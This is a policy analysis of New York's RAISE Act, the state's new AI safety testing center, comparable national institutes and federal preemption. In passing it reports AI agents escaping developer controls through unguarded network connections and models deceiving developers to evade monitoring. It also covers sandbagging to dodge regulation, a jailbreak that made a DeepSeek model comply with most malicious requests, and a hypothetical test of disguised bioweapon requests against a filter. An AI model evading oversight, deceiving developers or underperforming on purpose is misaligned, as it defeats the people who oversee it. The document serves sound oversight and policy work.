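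The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also do one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a model coached a criminal through every step of an attack on a power grid, the developer could argue that the criminal was supervising the model and that the act did not apply.

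The center's testers should keep this distinction in mind. A hacking test in which an agent works alone, as in the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range, fits the definition well. A study of how much a model helps a human hacker may matter as much for public safety but would carry less legal weight.

### Would the state have heard about this year's incidents?

The act also defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and it counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

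If the act had been in force this year, developers would probably not have had to report most of the escapes that Hochul's government cited as reasons for tighter oversight. The agents hacked other companies, but there were no reports that anyone was physically hurt, and an agent can evade its developer's controls through an unguarded network connection without deceiving anyone. The broader 2025 version of the act covered events that increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

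New York's deadline, by contrast, is short. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Davis Polk. The 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot put off the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But because the reporting requirement covers only a narrow class of events, the state will learn about most near misses from the news.

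### Who enforces the act

DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. It registers developers, receives their reports and can write rules to carry out the act. From January 2028 it must publish an annual report on incidents and recommend changes to the law. Its deputy director, Gilman, was head of compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School, Spangler reported.

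Registration has been open since 10 November and mostly collects identifying information. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and every developer must name people the state can contact. DIGIT will publish a list of registered companies and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register.

Apart from registration and fees, the act leaves enforcement to the attorney general, Letitia James. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement from Gounardes, instead describes DIGIT as the office that will enforce the law. James can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its framework. A court sets the penalty based on how severe the violation is. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

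On 17 November James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In September her office had publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or potentially illegal AI development. The portal may become one of the state's best sources of evidence, because employees can see whether a company follows its framework and outsiders usually cannot.

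The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026), the current penalty section, applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the section sets no fine if they fail to do so. The attorney general might be able to use New York's general law against repeated illegality in business, since the act leaves other legal remedies in place.

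### What the state has said about the center's role

Accounts of the launch differ in how definitely they describe the center's role. Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* reports that the researchers will test and evaluate safety frameworks as well as AI systems, as the state's press release promises. Politico, quoted by Slashdot, reported only that Hochul's office "hopes" they will scrutinize the frameworks. According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, the center will work with DIGIT at the state's request.

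These accounts are compatible, since the state plans for the researchers to assess frameworks but no law obliges them to. The center would be an adviser whether "at the state's request" means that the state has already asked for continuing help or that it will ask case by case.

The RAISE Act does not mention the center. Gounardes introduced the bill amending the act on 8 January 2026, 13 days before Hochul announced the center, and the launch coverage cites no other statute that gives the center a role. The center has no legal power to demand documents, fine a company or order changes to a model.

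Several parts of the act could still be useful to the center. Large developers must publish their frameworks, so the center's researchers can read them as soon as they appear in January. Members of the public, including those researchers, can report critical safety incidents to DIGIT. DIGIT must review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public, so it would help if DIGIT promised in writing to review any report from the center.

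DIGIT can also share incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments with "other governmental entities". Binghamton might qualify because it is a SUNY campus. The center's directors, Morrisett and Wing, work for private universities, so they might not be allowed to read a report that DIGIT sent to Binghamton. A formal agreement naming the people who may see the material would solve this problem and fit the act's requirement to limit access to the summaries.

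The act may also provide money for testing by the center, because large developers must pay the costs of administering the act in proportional shares. If DIGIT hired a five-person team from the center for $1.4 million a year and split the bill equally among ten developers, each would pay $140,000. Since the state would set the charge and choose the work, the developers would have less influence over the testers than if they hired them directly. This would be a natural use of the fees, though a developer could dispute whether optional testing is part of "administering" the act.

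DIGIT will need technical help from scientists to judge whether a biological-weapons threshold makes sense, or whether a company's test could have detected the danger. The only DIGIT employee Hochul has introduced publicly is a compliance lawyer. The Department of Financial Services has long experience examining banks and can inspect their records, but the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no similar power over AI developers.

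### Suppose the center finds a broken safeguard

In a hypothetical case, a large developer sells access to a frontier model with dangerous biological knowledge. The developer states in its framework that a filter blocks at least 99% of requests for help with weapons. The center buys an ordinary account, sends 200 disguised requests for such help and gets useful answers to 12 of them.

If the filter stopped 99% of such requests, the center would expect about two answers. The chance of 12 or more would be about one in a million, assuming the requests were independent. The center can therefore be confident that the filter stops fewer than 99% of requests like its own. The company will reply that the 99% figure came from its own requests, which were easier.

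The center should tell the company first, so that it can repair the filter, and then write to DIGIT. The company doesn't have to report the failure as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. DIGIT can question the company's registered contact, who is responsible under the act for "receiving" inquiries, but the act sets no deadline for answering them. The act also does not let DIGIT order a repair or take the model off the market. If the answers are unsatisfactory, DIGIT can refer the matter to the attorney general, who would have to match the finding to one of the violations in the act.

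| Possible violation | What the test contributes | What the attorney general would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Not following the framework | Strong evidence, if the company committed itself to a 99% success rate in real use | If it committed itself only to a procedure, records showing that it skipped the procedure |
| A false or misleading statement | Evidence that the 99% figure gave readers the wrong impression | Grounds to reject the defense that the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
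| An incomplete transparency report | A reason to look more closely | Internal results that the company should have summarized and did not |
| Not reporting an incident | Nothing | An actual incident, such as an attack that used the model's answers |

The wording of the framework could decide the case. A company that writes "We will not offer this model unless the filter stops 99% of attempts" commits to a result, and the center's test could help prove that the company broke that commitment. If the company instead writes "We will test the filter before release and aim for 99%", it commits only to a procedure, which it could follow perfectly and still have a bad filter. Company lawyers will prefer the second wording, so in January the center could usefully sort the commitments in every framework into those an outsider could check and those nobody could.

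The center's letter matters as much as its test for the false-statement charge, because the act excuses a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time. Before the letter, the company can point to its own honest tests. If, after receiving it, the company repeats the 99% figure in its next transparency report without mentioning the center's result, that defense becomes much weaker. The center has no legal power, but it can make some future statements riskier by putting a company on notice. The center should send dated reports with the exact model version, requests and answers, and keep copies.

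A lawsuit would also test the center's methods. New York courts admit evidence from a novel scientific technique only if specialists in the field generally accept the technique. Sending a model requests and counting its answers is easy to defend, but a new interpretability probe would be much harder to use because researchers still dispute what its results mean.

The easiest violation to prove would be an incomplete framework. If a framework omits one of the ten subjects, or covers it in a single vague sentence, the company has arguably failed to publish a compliant document. The center could check every framework for this within weeks, and its scientists could explain what detail is missing. The attorney general would not need model tests or secret records to prove the violation.

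### Would companies still let the center in?

The more useful the center is to prosecutors, the less willing companies will be to give it access beyond what the public gets. A company that lends the center an unreleased model would want to know whether every embarrassing result will go to the attorney general.

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration does not use those reports to punish pilots, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. Pilots report more to NASA than they would to the agency that regulates them, so investigators learn about hazards before anyone dies.

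New York could adopt a similar division. The center would send DIGIT anything it learned from public products, open-weight models and published documents. Before a company shared material in confidence, it and the center would sign an agreement specifying what the center must pass on, including any immediate danger to life and any evidence that the company had deceived the public. Companies might still refuse to share material, but they would know the terms. Without a written policy, a careful general counsel will assume that "at the state's request" means the center could hand over anything the company shares.

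### Models below the threshold

The center can test any model it can get, but the RAISE Act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computing than that to train. He also wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train them had typically been too high.

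Some arithmetic shows how a very capable model can stay below the line. At six operations per token for each parameter in use, a model that uses 200 billion parameters and learns from 50 trillion tokens needs

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

If the developer uses another 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the act does not apply to the model. A later round of 2 × 10^25 would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make the model a frontier model. The developer would then have to publish a transparency report when it deployed the new version.

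The duties of a company like Anthropic depend on both the company and the model. Kaplan's "most" suggests that at least one Claude model took more than 10^26 operations to train. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. The definition has no time limit, so a company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller. A large frontier developer must have a framework for its frontier models, send DIGIT summaries of its risk assessments for the ones it uses internally, and register to operate any of them in New York.

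Almost none of this covers the smaller models. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model, and incident reports and internal risk summaries also concern only frontier models. If a Claude model below the threshold helped someone kill 60 people with a biological weapon, the act would not require Anthropic to tell DIGIT. A company that has never crossed the threshold has no duties under the act, regardless of its revenue or how dangerous its models are.

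A large developer's duty to follow its framework might extend beyond frontier models. The developer can choose to apply the framework to all of its models, and the attorney general can sue it for failing to comply with "its own" framework. The clause that allows the suit doesn't mention the size of the model. But another section limits the whole act to frontier models, so the developer would have a good defense.

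In the hypothetical case of the broken filter, the attorney general would therefore first have to establish how much computing went into training the model. The act does not require developers to publish that figure, and if outsiders' estimates are usually too high, the center can't supply it for a closed model. For an open-weight model, the center could often make a fair estimate from the number of parameters and the reported amount of training text. DIGIT can easily fix this, because the act lets it decide what the registration form must contain. It should ask each company for the training computing of every model it offers in New York, including those just below the threshold.

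Better training methods will widen the gap. If they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^26 in one year and 5.6 × 10^25 in two. By then a developer could build an equally dangerous model without any duty under the act. Legislators have added to the problem by removing distilled models from the definition. The developer of a large model would still have duties for that model, but not for a smaller distilled copy that it sold to the public.

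The computing threshold has advantages. A company can calculate its computing before training begins, so it knows whether the act will apply, and there is little to argue about in court. Ability is harder to measure, and a company could make its model underperform on a test to escape regulation. The best solution is probably to keep the threshold and add a second way for a model to qualify. For example, if a company has more than $500 million in revenue, the act could also cover any of its models that match an already covered model on tests of dangerous abilities.

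Someone independent would have to choose and run those tests, and this is the part of the RAISE Act where the center could be most useful. Its evaluations could show which models below the threshold are as capable as those above it. DIGIT could include that evidence in its first annual report, due in January 2028. But adding a new test to the definition would almost certainly require legislation, because rules can only carry out the act as written.

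Legislators can act before that report appears. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the law with closer scrutiny of model development, state-licensed audits and possible limits on the computing that AI companies use. If the new version keeps 10^26 operations as the only threshold for coverage, its stricter rules will miss the same models as the current ones.

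## How does the center compare with national AI safety institutes?

The center's closest counterparts are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI has far more money, staff and experience than the center will have for years. CAISI is weaker than one would expect of the federal government's AI tester, with a small budget and no permanent director, and by August 2026 it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. If the center publishes its results, it could soon give the American public more evidence about frontier models than CAISI does.

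### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It was renamed in February 2025, when the government shifted the institute's emphasis toward national security and crime. It is a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no statutory power over AI companies.

According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and access agreements with the major frontier developers. DSIT's research spending plans allocate it £60 million (about $80 million) a year through 2029–30. That is up to $800,000 a year for each technical employee, although some of it pays for computing, other staff and grants to outside researchers. The center has $75,000 a year for each of its 80 researchers, if the gifts last five years.

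In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million, nearly three times the $55 million announced for the center. If AISI spends the money evenly over the four years of its existing plan, its budget will rise by half.

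AISI has priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI, which is much faster than Empire AI's Beta. This access helps mainly with research and tests of open-weight models.

AISI's most valuable asset is its access to models before release, which depends on the companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. It also describes how easily AISI could lose that access. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, and by mid-November it was testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Seventeen days is a long time in this work, since AISI needed only four to run that model on its hardest network.

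The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to make AISI's position more secure. *Guardrails for growth*, which the committee published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of legal power to obtain models. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

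The RAISE Act partly fills two of the ten gaps for New York, those on incident reporting and safety evidence before release. But it does not let the state demand a model for testing or block a release, powers that Britain also lacks.

AISI works closely with Britain's intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in early 2026, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. GCHQ's cybersecurity arm helped review the design of AISI's hardest network test. Such help lets testers compare a simulated attack with what hostile states do.

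The UK AI Security Institute publishes a lot, including test results, methods, a report on trends in frontier AI, and its evaluation software, Inspect, but it withholds details that would help attackers or reveal a company's secrets.

### The American institute

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Morales (2026) reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump had told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

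No law has specifically established CAISI, so an administration can reorganize it without asking Congress. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, gives the most detailed account of CAISI's present condition. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

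Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen, but more money would do little for public trust while CAISI's findings stay unpublished.

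CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary, like AISI's. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The White House's request to hold models back from AISI implies that American agencies still review some models early, but the terms are hard to learn. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process remained confidential.

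In 2025, the Commerce Department made CAISI responsible for unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping with hacking or biological weapons. CAISI works with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies on classified work, while the New York center has no comparable partners.

CAISI used to publish useful results. In late 2024 it and AISI jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published reports on both. In 2025 it evaluated three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof of American dominance in AI. The numbers may well be right, but a reader in another country could reasonably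 want someone else to check them.

Some federal measurement work still reaches the public. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST program that will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other testers can use a benchmark, but it doesn't replace the missing reports on how safe particular models are.

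### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal power that AISI, CAISI and the center lack. The EU's AI Act lets it demand information about a general-purpose model from the developer. If the answers are inadequate, or if it is investigating a serious risk to the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

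The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, and the office has much less testing experience than AISI. In 2025 it offered outside contractors about €9 million to help evaluate models. The office's legal reach is wider than New York's because the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the RAISE Act's threshold. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would meet the AI Act's presumption but fall just below New York's threshold.

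### The four bodies side by side

| | New York center | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | University center; no known statute | Part of a government department; no power over companies | Part of NIST; bill to put it into law pending in June | AI Act, with power to evaluate models |
| **Budget** | $6 million a year if the gifts last five years; state operating support unknown | £60 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
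| **Staff** | Two interim directors; 80 researchers planned; their hours unknown | Over 100 technical staff | Number unknown; acting director | Over 125 in 2025, not all technical |
| **Computing** | Shared use of Empire AI's 480 GPUs; reserved share unknown | Priority on national AI supercomputers | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Agreements with companies** | None announced | With the major frontier developers | Voluntary, including Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 | Many developers have signed its code of practice |
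| **Access before release** | None announced | Yes, by consent | Yes, by consent | No routine access |
| **Classified information** | No known arrangement | Close ties to intelligence agencies | Through other federal agencies | Unknown |
| **Publication** | No evaluations yet; policy unknown | Many results, methods and tools | Stopped publishing its reports on AI systems | Mainly rules and guidance |

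The center's budget is surprisingly close to CAISI's. Its $6 million is 60% of what the federal government spends on CAISI, and the state's operating support could make up the difference. But CAISI can draw on NIST's laboratories and administration, and it has years of experience that the center lacks.

The staff row is the easiest to misread because AISI's 100 technical employees work there full time, while the center's 80 researchers would probably spend only a small part of their time on its work.

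### What a state center lacks

A state center lacks the intelligence agencies' secret information, which makes it nearly impossible to test well for some dangers. If a model gives detailed advice on designing a nuclear weapon, for example, most of the information needed to check that advice is secret under federal law. Anthropic has therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, to test its models for such knowledge. The center should leave nuclear tests to the federal government, but it can do much more on cybersecurity, where most of the knowledge is public.

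Individual researchers could get security clearances through federal contracts, but many universities limit or refuse classified work on campus. A tester with secret evidence also has trouble publishing, so the center would lose one of its main advantages.

New York can't make treaties either, because the US Constitution forbids it. A binding agreement with a foreign government would generally need the consent of Congress. The universities can still sign research agreements with institutions abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up organizations like AISI, often with British help. Binghamton could ask several of these organizations to share tests and compare results without a treaty.

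The center's weaker bargaining position is a bigger problem. A national government can offer an AI company large contracts and warnings about spies, and it can threaten export controls. The White House interrupted a close ally's access to new models with a request. It could make the same request about a center in a state whose governor regularly attacks the president's AI policy, and an American company would find it hard to refuse. Companies won't want to leave New York's market, which has nearly 20 million residents and much of the country's financial industry, but they can keep selling there without lending the center anything.

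That is one more reason to start with public products and open-weight models, since Washington can't easily cut off access to either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that even AISI do more work that doesn't rely on early access, such as setting requirements for the firms that test AI for the government and researching ways to trace what AI agents do. They chose these tasks for Britain, but New York could take on both with the access it already has.

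### What a state center has

The center's independence from the federal government matters more now than it would have two years ago. No White House official can tell Morrisett or Wing to hold back a report, and a change of president won't affect their jobs. But Columbia and Cornell rely on federal research grants, which gives the federal government some indirect influence over them.

Although the center is removed from the federal government, it has close ties to the state government. Governor Hochul launched it, and the state will pay part of its costs. A governor who had just celebrated a company's new office in Manhattan might not welcome a report that the company's model helps people make poisons. The center needs a written rule that its directors decide what to publish and when, but the state has not announced one.

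University researchers have a strong habit of publishing and some legal reasons to do it. Tenure protects professors who reach unpopular conclusions. Federal export rules also largely exempt university research from licensing if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor can check a draft for its own confidential information without ending the exemption, but a general right to veto publication would end it. Universities with many foreign students and postdocs rely on this exemption, so their lawyers will probably resist a contract that lets an AI company suppress a finding.

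Professors also have less incentive than government testers to do routine testing. They get promoted for new ideas, and journal editors rarely want a paper reporting that a new model behaves much like the previous one. AISI can assign someone to do that work, but the center will have to pay for it directly or it won't get much.

The center's large faculty pool is an advantage, even if each professor gives little time. AISI has to hire a specialist or find a partner before it can study a new subject. New York's universities already employ experts on subjects from hospital equipment to electricity markets, and the center could enlist one for a month.

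The RAISE Act will also often let the center compare a test result with a commitment that the company is legally required to keep. AISI has no such commitments to use, because no British law makes a company publish a safety framework. The European office can make similar comparisons, and it also has the power to demand the model.

### Would a second tester waste effort?

Duplication is a fairly strong argument against the center. Few people can do this work, and AISI already does it with more than ten times the money. If the center built a network much like AISI's, its engineers would spend months learning what AISI could have told them. Companies would also have to prepare models and answer questions for another set of testers in the busy period just before a release.

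But testers make mistakes, and a second team may catch them. AISI's hardest network test, for example, had a setup error. A second team building its own network probably wouldn't have made the same error, and its results would have helped show how much the error mattered.

The benefit depends on how different the two testers are. Suppose each of them has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time:

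0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Now suppose that half of each tester's misses have a common cause, such as a flawed task that both use. The common cause operates 10% of the time, and in the remaining 90% each tester misses the ability with a chance of one in nine. The chance that both miss it is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^2 ≈ 0.11

The second tester still helps, but much less. Several national institutes already use AISI's Inspect, which makes results easier to compare but means a bug in Inspect could affect them all. The center should use Inspect to save money, write many of its own tasks, and occasionally run a test with different software.

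The center does not need to repeat every evaluation, but CAISI's DeepSeek report would be a good one to repeat early because the models' weights are public. Each model had 671 billion parameters, so eight of Beta's GPUs could hold a copy with plenty of memory left over. If the center got similar results, people who distrust the Commerce Department would have more reason to believe CAISI's findings. If it didn't, both teams could check whether differences in their prompts or scoring explained the gap.

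For closed models, the center could test one or two of AISI's published findings a year with a different method. Most of its effort should go to questions that AISI has covered less, such as the behavior of large groups of agents and the promises in companies' frameworks. Duplicating CAISI's work is hardly a concern at present, because the public can't learn from unpublished evaluations.

### Is it the first state AI testing program?

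Some versions of the claim that the center is a first are easier to defend than others. Slashdot, summarizing Politico's report, called it the "Nation's First State AI Testing Program". News 12 quoted Hochul as announcing "a first in the nation AI research institute" and reported that she considered it the first statewide one. CBS News called it the first center of its kind in the country, which is hard to dispute because the kind is unspecified. Shanklin (2026), in the Engadget article *New York will independently test AI models*, described the center's job as checking AI companies' work instead of taking their word.

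Hochul's version of the claim is the weakest, because Empire AI is also a statewide body for AI research, and its first machine had been running for two years when she spoke. In January, SUNY called the center the first independent one at a public university, which overlooked Berkeley's. A later SUNY announcement dropped the word "public", implying that the center also came before those at Stanford and MIT. Binghamton University was more careful, calling it "one of the nation's first".

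The claim about testing is better, but it depends on what "AI testing" means. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has issued permits for testing self-driving cars since 2014, although the companies do the testing. Utah opened an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, which can relax the state's rules for a company while it tries out a product under supervision. In one such trial, announced in January 2026, an AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic illnesses, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. This is a state program for testing AI, and in some ways it is more practical than New York's because it involves real patients. Texas passed a law in 2025 creating a similar program that lets companies try out AI systems for up to three years.

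These programs test particular uses of AI, usually at the request of a company that wants to sell a product. None of them is responsible for testing whether the newest general-purpose models can break into networks or help build weapons.

Researchers at state universities have also done that kind of testing. In 2024 a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign gave GPT-4 tools and descriptions of 15 known security flaws, and the model exploited 87% of them. A year later, researchers at Berkeley published CyberGym, a set of more than 1,500 hacking tasks taken from real software. Both teams were independent of the developers, but they chose their own projects, and no state had asked them to keep testing new models.

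California is the state most likely to have been first, because it has many of the AI companies and passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, before New York finalized its own. Developers report critical incidents under the law to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law doesn't give that office a team to test models. SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably belong to the University of California. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027. CalCompute is a counterpart to Empire AI, and New York is well ahead in building machines. If California builds the cluster, its universities could add a testing center fairly quickly.

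A state could also license private testers. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. This could provide more testers than a single public center, and companies would pay for them. But developers could shop for the most lenient certifier, much as banks once shopped for favorable credit ratings. A public center could reduce that risk by repeating a sample of the private testers' work. New York may need a center for such checks if it adopts the state-licensed audits in the proposed second version of the RAISE Act.

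The claim is therefore probably true in a narrow sense. New York appears to be the first state to give a public research center the ongoing job of testing many companies' frontier models for safety and security. It is at least the first to announce such a program, though another state could still publish results first.

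## Could the federal government block or replace what New York is doing?

The federal government probably can't close the center, because New York is paying for research there rather than regulating anyone. Congress could override the RAISE Act, but President Trump can't do so alone. As of early December 2026, no federal suit against the act was known, and the three main AI bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. The federal government could put more pressure on the center through the research grants its universities depend on.

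### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. He argued that "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" would hold back American AI companies, especially start-ups. He also complained that some state laws regulated business beyond the state's borders, and that some, such as a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, forced ideological bias into AI models. He wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard". Until it did, he wanted federal agencies to act against the most onerous state laws.

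The complaint that state laws burden start-ups is weak against the RAISE Act, because the act's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The complaint that states regulate beyond their borders is stronger, because a California company has to comply if it offers a frontier model in New York. New York could also make the patchwork of state laws worse if its proposed second RAISE Act differs greatly from California's law.

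Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state AI laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with such laws unless the states promised not to enforce them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

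The order has exceptions for child safety, for AI computing and data centers, and for a state's own purchase and use of AI. These would seem to cover Empire AI and a rule that New York buy AI only from companies that accept outside testing. But the exceptions apply only to the bill that Trump asked his advisers to draft for Congress, not to the Task Force or the grant conditions.

The order doesn't name the RAISE Act. Bullock, a legal researcher, noted in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that a leaked draft had attacked California's similar law, SB 53, and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculative. Trump signed a version without either passage, but Bullock still thought the administration would probably target both states' laws.

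### What the administration has done since

The Justice Department created the Task Force on 9 January 2026. In April the department joined xAI's suit against the Colorado law, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. This was apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court rules on an injunction. The equal protection argument would not work against the RAISE Act, which does not deal with discrimination.

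The rest of the program has moved slowly. Commerce's list was due on 11 March, but Jenner & Block wrote in a May newsletter that the department had not yet published it. The countdown to the FCC's deadline starts only when Commerce publishes the list. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported in late September that the notice tying broadband money to state AI laws, also due in March, had not come out either.

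The most direct threat to the RAISE Act has come from Congress. In February, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York asked Commerce to put the act on its list, arguing that it made New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026). Ryan Thompson, a lawyer S&P Global interviewed, advised companies to keep complying with state laws until a court tells them otherwise. New York is preparing to enforce its own, and the attorney general's new AI unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

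Meanwhile, the White House has become more interested in oversight. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. In June, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). If the center gets early access to models, it will have to compete with federal testers for the same few weeks.

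On 3 December a separate White House task force and AI company leaders set deadlines for parts of an accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, the day before the RAISE Act's duties begin. The administration will have trouble persuading a judge that New York's paperwork is too burdensome when it is itself asking companies for early access and outside audits.

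But in September the White House was still saying that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Hochul's spokesperson told Spangler that the governor "will use every tool at her disposal to keep New Yorkers safe".

### Why an executive order is not enough

The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order instructs the president's own officials, so it generally can't override a state law unless Congress or the Constitution has given the president that power. Bullock points out that Trump's order does not claim to override state law.

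A federal agency can preempt state law with a regulation only if Congress has authorized it to regulate the subject. The FCC has authority over telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, called FCC action against state AI laws "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. Congress had not forbidden the law, but the Court found that it interfered with the president's agreements with foreign governments. Federal lawyers could cite that ruling to argue that the RAISE Act, also a disclosure law, interferes with the president's policy on competition with China. But neither Trump's order nor the accord with AI companies is an agreement with another country, and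 in 2008 the Court refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas's court rules.

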